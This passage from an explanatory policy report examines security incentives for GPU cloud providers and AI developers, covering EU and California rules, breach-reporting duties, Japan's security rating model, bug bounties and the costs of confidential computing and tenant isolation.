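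The United States relies more on its power as a customer. Federal agencies generally need FedRAMP approval for the cloud services they use, but a GPU cloud that doesn't want federal customers can ignore the program. In a 2021 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Herr proposed that Congress make providers explain which threats they planned for and what compromises they made in their designs. That would address the problem that approving one service reveals little about the systems underneath it.

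Government purchasing standards can also help private customers. An Australian commenter on the essay wrote that many private customers there pay close attention to the government's cloud certificates, which gives providers another reason to earn them. This is only one reader's impression. Private customers would benefit less if a provider built a separate cloud for government, since they would remain on the old one.

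### Security duties of AI developers

AI developers mostly set their own security rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such efforts were voluntary, although a few governments had begun to turn some practices into law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

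A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the developer should expect. This minimum resembles RAND's level 3. The code is vaguer about foreign intelligence agencies, even though developers have the weakest private incentive to guard against them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

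The law does not require any particular level of security or an outside audit. A developer could therefore promise very little and keep its promise. The public can still compare what companies have promised, but this creates pressure only if customers or investors care about the differences. A cautious developer might also write a vaguer framework to reduce its legal risk.

Outside audits could show whether developers keep their promises. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias, but the ranking is still a survey of opinion, not evidence that audits prevent breaches.

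### Reporting breaches

Under NIS2, a cloud provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It must also tell affected customers where appropriate. Under the European Commission's regulation, any suspected malicious breach of customers' data is significant, even if it affects only one tenant. An accidental breach is significant if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

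Rules for AI developers differ on whether they must report stolen model weights before the theft has hurt anyone.

| Rule | Is the theft reportable if nobody has been hurt? | First report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 rules for cloud providers | Yes, if the weights are the provider's trade secret or a tenant's data | Within 24 hours |
| EU code for AI developers | Yes, if the theft is a serious security breach | Within 5 days |
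| California's SB 53 | No, the theft must have caused death or injury | Within 15 days |

California's rule would therefore not cover a theft by a foreign agency that kept its copy secret. It also appears not to cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed a company without injuring anyone, unless they fall into another of the law's categories. These deadlines all start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that keeps poor records will have less to report.

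Liability makes companies more tempted to hide breaches, and a duty to report counters that temptation. NIS2 provides that reporting a breach does not itself increase a company's liability. Victims can still sue over the breach, so this protection removes only part of the reason to hide it.

The best-known evidence on such duties comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks. States passed these laws at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used these differences to compare changes in reported identity theft from 2002 to 2009 between states that had passed a law and states that had not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

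The comparison accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but a state may have passed other measures against fraud at the same time. The laws may also have made victims more likely to report identity theft, which would hide part of the benefit. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of companies protecting data better from that of warned customers closing their accounts faster. Only better protection would mean that disclosure had improved companies' incentives. The study also measured identity theft, which is not the main danger when someone copies a model or a company's confidential files.

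Disclosure can also help attackers, because other criminals may use a flaw if a provider announces it before fixing it. NIS2 therefore sends the first reports to government response teams, which must protect the company's commercial interests and can inform the public later if necessary. Researchers often delay public disclosure too, as SemiAnalysis did with its 90-day deadlines.

### Public ratings and bug bounties

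A public rating could give buyers more information than a pass or fail. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced plans for such a system in December 2025. A company can declare that it meets the three-star standard if a security expert confirms this, but four stars require certification by an outside body. Five stars are for work with the highest security needs, such as defense. Buyers will be able to look up ratings in a public registry, which should spare suppliers from answering a different security questionnaire for each customer.

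*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to predict which rating level a company would choose. A higher rating reduces the company's expected losses and brings in business. The extra profit from having a rating rather than none is πNθ, where π is the profit per deal, N is the number of deals open to a company with that rating, and θ is the share of the market that has adopted the system. This is a network effect, because a rating becomes more valuable as more companies use the system.

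In their main simulation, a company that spent nothing on security would expect to lose 250,000, and each deal brings a profit of 1,000. Their formulas give these results.

| Rating | Security spending | Remaining expected loss | Deals available at full adoption | Adoption at which companies choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,700 | 13,100 | 0 | Below 11% |
| Three stars | 60,000 | 2,300 | 100 | 11% |
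| Four stars | 75,000 | 600 | 120 | 66% |
| Five stars | 105,000 | 40 | 150 | 98% |

Companies get three stars to avoid losing the business they already have. Four stars bring in only 20 more deals, so they are worth the extra cost only once most of the market uses the system.

Making the lowest level cheaper can keep companies from moving beyond it. If three stars cost only 50,000, companies join when adoption reaches about 3% but never move up to four stars, even at full adoption. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". In the simulation, the cheaper level also provides less protection, leaving an expected loss of about 5,000. They acknowledge that a subsidy would work better than this result suggests, because it could reduce a company's costs without weakening the standard.

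If every level costs 100,000 more, no company joins. Subsidies can help companies join, but they do little to get them to higher levels unless some buyers insist on the higher ratings. Governments could create that demand by requiring four stars for their own contracts.

Kanai and Matsuura chose the costs and market sizes to make the rating levels compete, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not predict outcomes in Japan. The model also leaves out losses to outsiders. Moving from no rating to five stars costs a company about 66,300 but cuts its own expected loss by only 13,100. If the extra deals are all taken from rivals, society benefits only when outsiders would lose at least four times as much as the company.

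The benefit may be smaller still if attackers read the registry. Kanai and Matsuura assume that a high rating discourages attackers, but some may attack a company with fewer stars instead. A published list of well-protected companies would then help them find poorly protected ones.

Bug bounties can reveal flaws to a provider without making them public. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing a breach this year that would cost the provider $800,000 and outsiders $7.2 million. Finding and fixing it would save the provider $40,000 on average and everyone together $400,000. The provider has no reason to pay a researcher more than $40,000, even if a larger reward would attract more researchers. This may help explain why so few GPU clouds have paid programs, although some may not have the staff to handle the reports.

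NIS2 is meant to encourage such research without requiring companies to pay for it. Each country must choose a government response team to act as an intermediary between researchers and companies. The directive also suggests that governments protect researchers from prosecution and civil claims. This matters to researchers who test a cloud's isolation, because the provider could treat the test as an attack.

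### What stronger isolation costs

Rules and ratings are meant to make companies more careful, while isolation makes tenants less dependent on that care. The options differ in who pays for them and what they leave unprotected.

| Measure | Who pays first | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole servers for one tenant | Tenant | Unused capacity | Shared networks and management systems |
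| A virtual machine around each tenant's containers | Provider | Some memory, and engineers' time | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| Safer default settings | Provider | Redesign and customer complaints | Old accounts, and customers who change the settings |
| Hardware that keeps data protected while in use | Tenant | Slower work or more expensive equipment | Physical attacks and flaws in the chips |

Tenants who rent whole servers lose some of the savings from pooling. Without sharing, the toy retailer and the tax adviser from the first example need 67% more servers. Small tenants lose even more when providers rent out only whole servers. A start-up that needs two chips but has to rent a server with eight pays for four times what it uses.

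Running a tenant's containers inside a virtual machine can add little overhead. *Firecracker* (Agache and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Amazon, reports that each of its small virtual machines used less than 5 megabytes of extra memory and started in about an eighth of a second. Those measurements were made on ordinary processors, and GPU servers are harder to divide. But in SemiAnalysis's tests, this kind of barrier still separated tenants after the testers broke out of their containers.

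Safer defaults are often the cheapest protection per tenant. But providers often apply them only to new accounts, to avoid disrupting existing customers. If a provider has 10,000 tenants and gains 1,000 a year, a new default protects only about 9% of its tenants after the first year.

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or traveling across a network, but the computer has to decrypt the data to process it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the data in a protected area that the provider's software can't read. The chip also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which the tenant can check before sending any data. This helps with the lemons problem, because the tenant can verify one part of the provider's security without relying on the provider's promises.

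The slowdown is small for running AI models. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4% to 8%, and by less when the chips processed more text at once. A start-up that spends $140,000 a year on eight chips would need to spend another $6,000 to $12,000 to get the same work done. If a breach would cost it $3 million, the protection would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of a breach by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

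Training a model across several protected GPUs can be much slower, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and must encrypt it each time. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that each step took about eight times as long on average with four protected GPUs. At that rate, a $1 million training run would cost $8 million. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, and the company says they run at nearly full speed. If so, developers could protect weights during training as well, but they would first have to rent or buy the new chips.

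Confidential computing is also vulnerable to physical attacks, which matters when the tenant distrusts the provider. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker could also undermine the signed records for Nvidia's GPUs. An intruder on the internet could not do this, but a dishonest data center employee might. The tenant therefore still depends on the provider to keep the servers physically secure.

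In Gekker and colleagues' survey, confidential computing ranked fourth in importance but was not among the six most cost-effective priorities. A tamper-resistant hardware module for holding model weights ranked eighth in importance. Such a module could address physical attacks, but a developer would pay to design it while outsiders received much of the benefit.

### Small providers and concentration

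Many compliance costs depend little on a company's size. Suppose a rule costs every provider $1 million a year. A GPU cloud with 1,000 chips would spend almost 6% of its $17.5 million revenue on compliance, while one with 100,000 chips would spend less than 0.1%. Some small providers might close or sell to larger ones.

Having fewer providers could make tenants safer on average, but a failure at a large provider would harm more of them at once. Tenants would also find it harder to leave, and the remaining providers would have less reason to compete on security.

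Exempting small companies avoids some of this harm but can leave out companies that many people depend on. For example, a GPU cloud with 300 chips might host an inference provider that serves thousands of people. NIS2 lets countries include a small company if its failure could seriously affect public safety or spread through the economy. To use that power, a government would first have to find out who depends on the company, and users often don't know that they do.

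Regulators could instead reduce the cost of proving good security. If 20 customers each send a provider a different questionnaire that takes $10,000 of staff time to answer, the provider spends $200,000. A single independent test for $100,000 would save the provider money and could reveal more, if customers accepted the result and the test covered isolation between tenants.
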